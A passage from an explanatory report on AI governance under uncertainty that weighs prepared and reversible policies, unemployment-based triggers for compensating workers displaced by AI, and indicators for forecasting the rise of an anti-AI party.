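If *q* is the chance of rapid losses, the prepared programme costs 3 + 42*q* on average. That is cheaper than doing nothing when *q* is above 5%, and cheaper than the permanent programme when *q* is below 71%. An economist who thinks the chance is 14% and an AI executive who thinks it is 60% would both choose the prepared programme, so the decision doesn't have to wait until they agree on the forecast.

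*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) applies this approach to the most advanced AI systems, and warns that without agreed triggers governments will either fail to act or improvise in a crisis. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that regulators need the resources to act early and expand their response quickly. However, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues report in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that few organisations use such methods.

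Reversible policies are valuable for the same reason. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI rules as provisional and designing them from the start so that they can be revised or withdrawn. A temporary limit on AI in hiring, for instance, does little harm if the fears prove wrong. But governments should make payments to displaced workers hard to undo, even if the payments start only when a trigger is met, because voters who lost from trade seem to have doubted promises of compensation.

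Hall proposes triggers of this kind, under which AI companies would share profits only if measured job losses reached a certain level. He predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two points and people clearly blame AI, though he admits the two-point figure is arbitrary. American unemployment was 4.3% in spring 2026, so a two-point rise would take it to 6.3%. In the economists' rapid scenario, unemployment reaches only 6%, because many people who lose their jobs stop looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. A trigger based on unemployment could therefore fail to start the payments even after AI had eliminated 10 million jobs. The share of adults in work would be a better measure, but a government would still have to decide in advance who judges whether AI caused any fall in it.

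Political forecasts need indicators and dates too. For the anti-AI party, a forecaster could track the share of adults in work, polls on whom people blame for job losses, and the number of parties that put limits on AI first in their programmes. If no new or small party has put limits on AI first by the end of 2029, there will be almost no time left for the main route, and the estimate should fall from about 13% to about 5% to reflect only the other routes.
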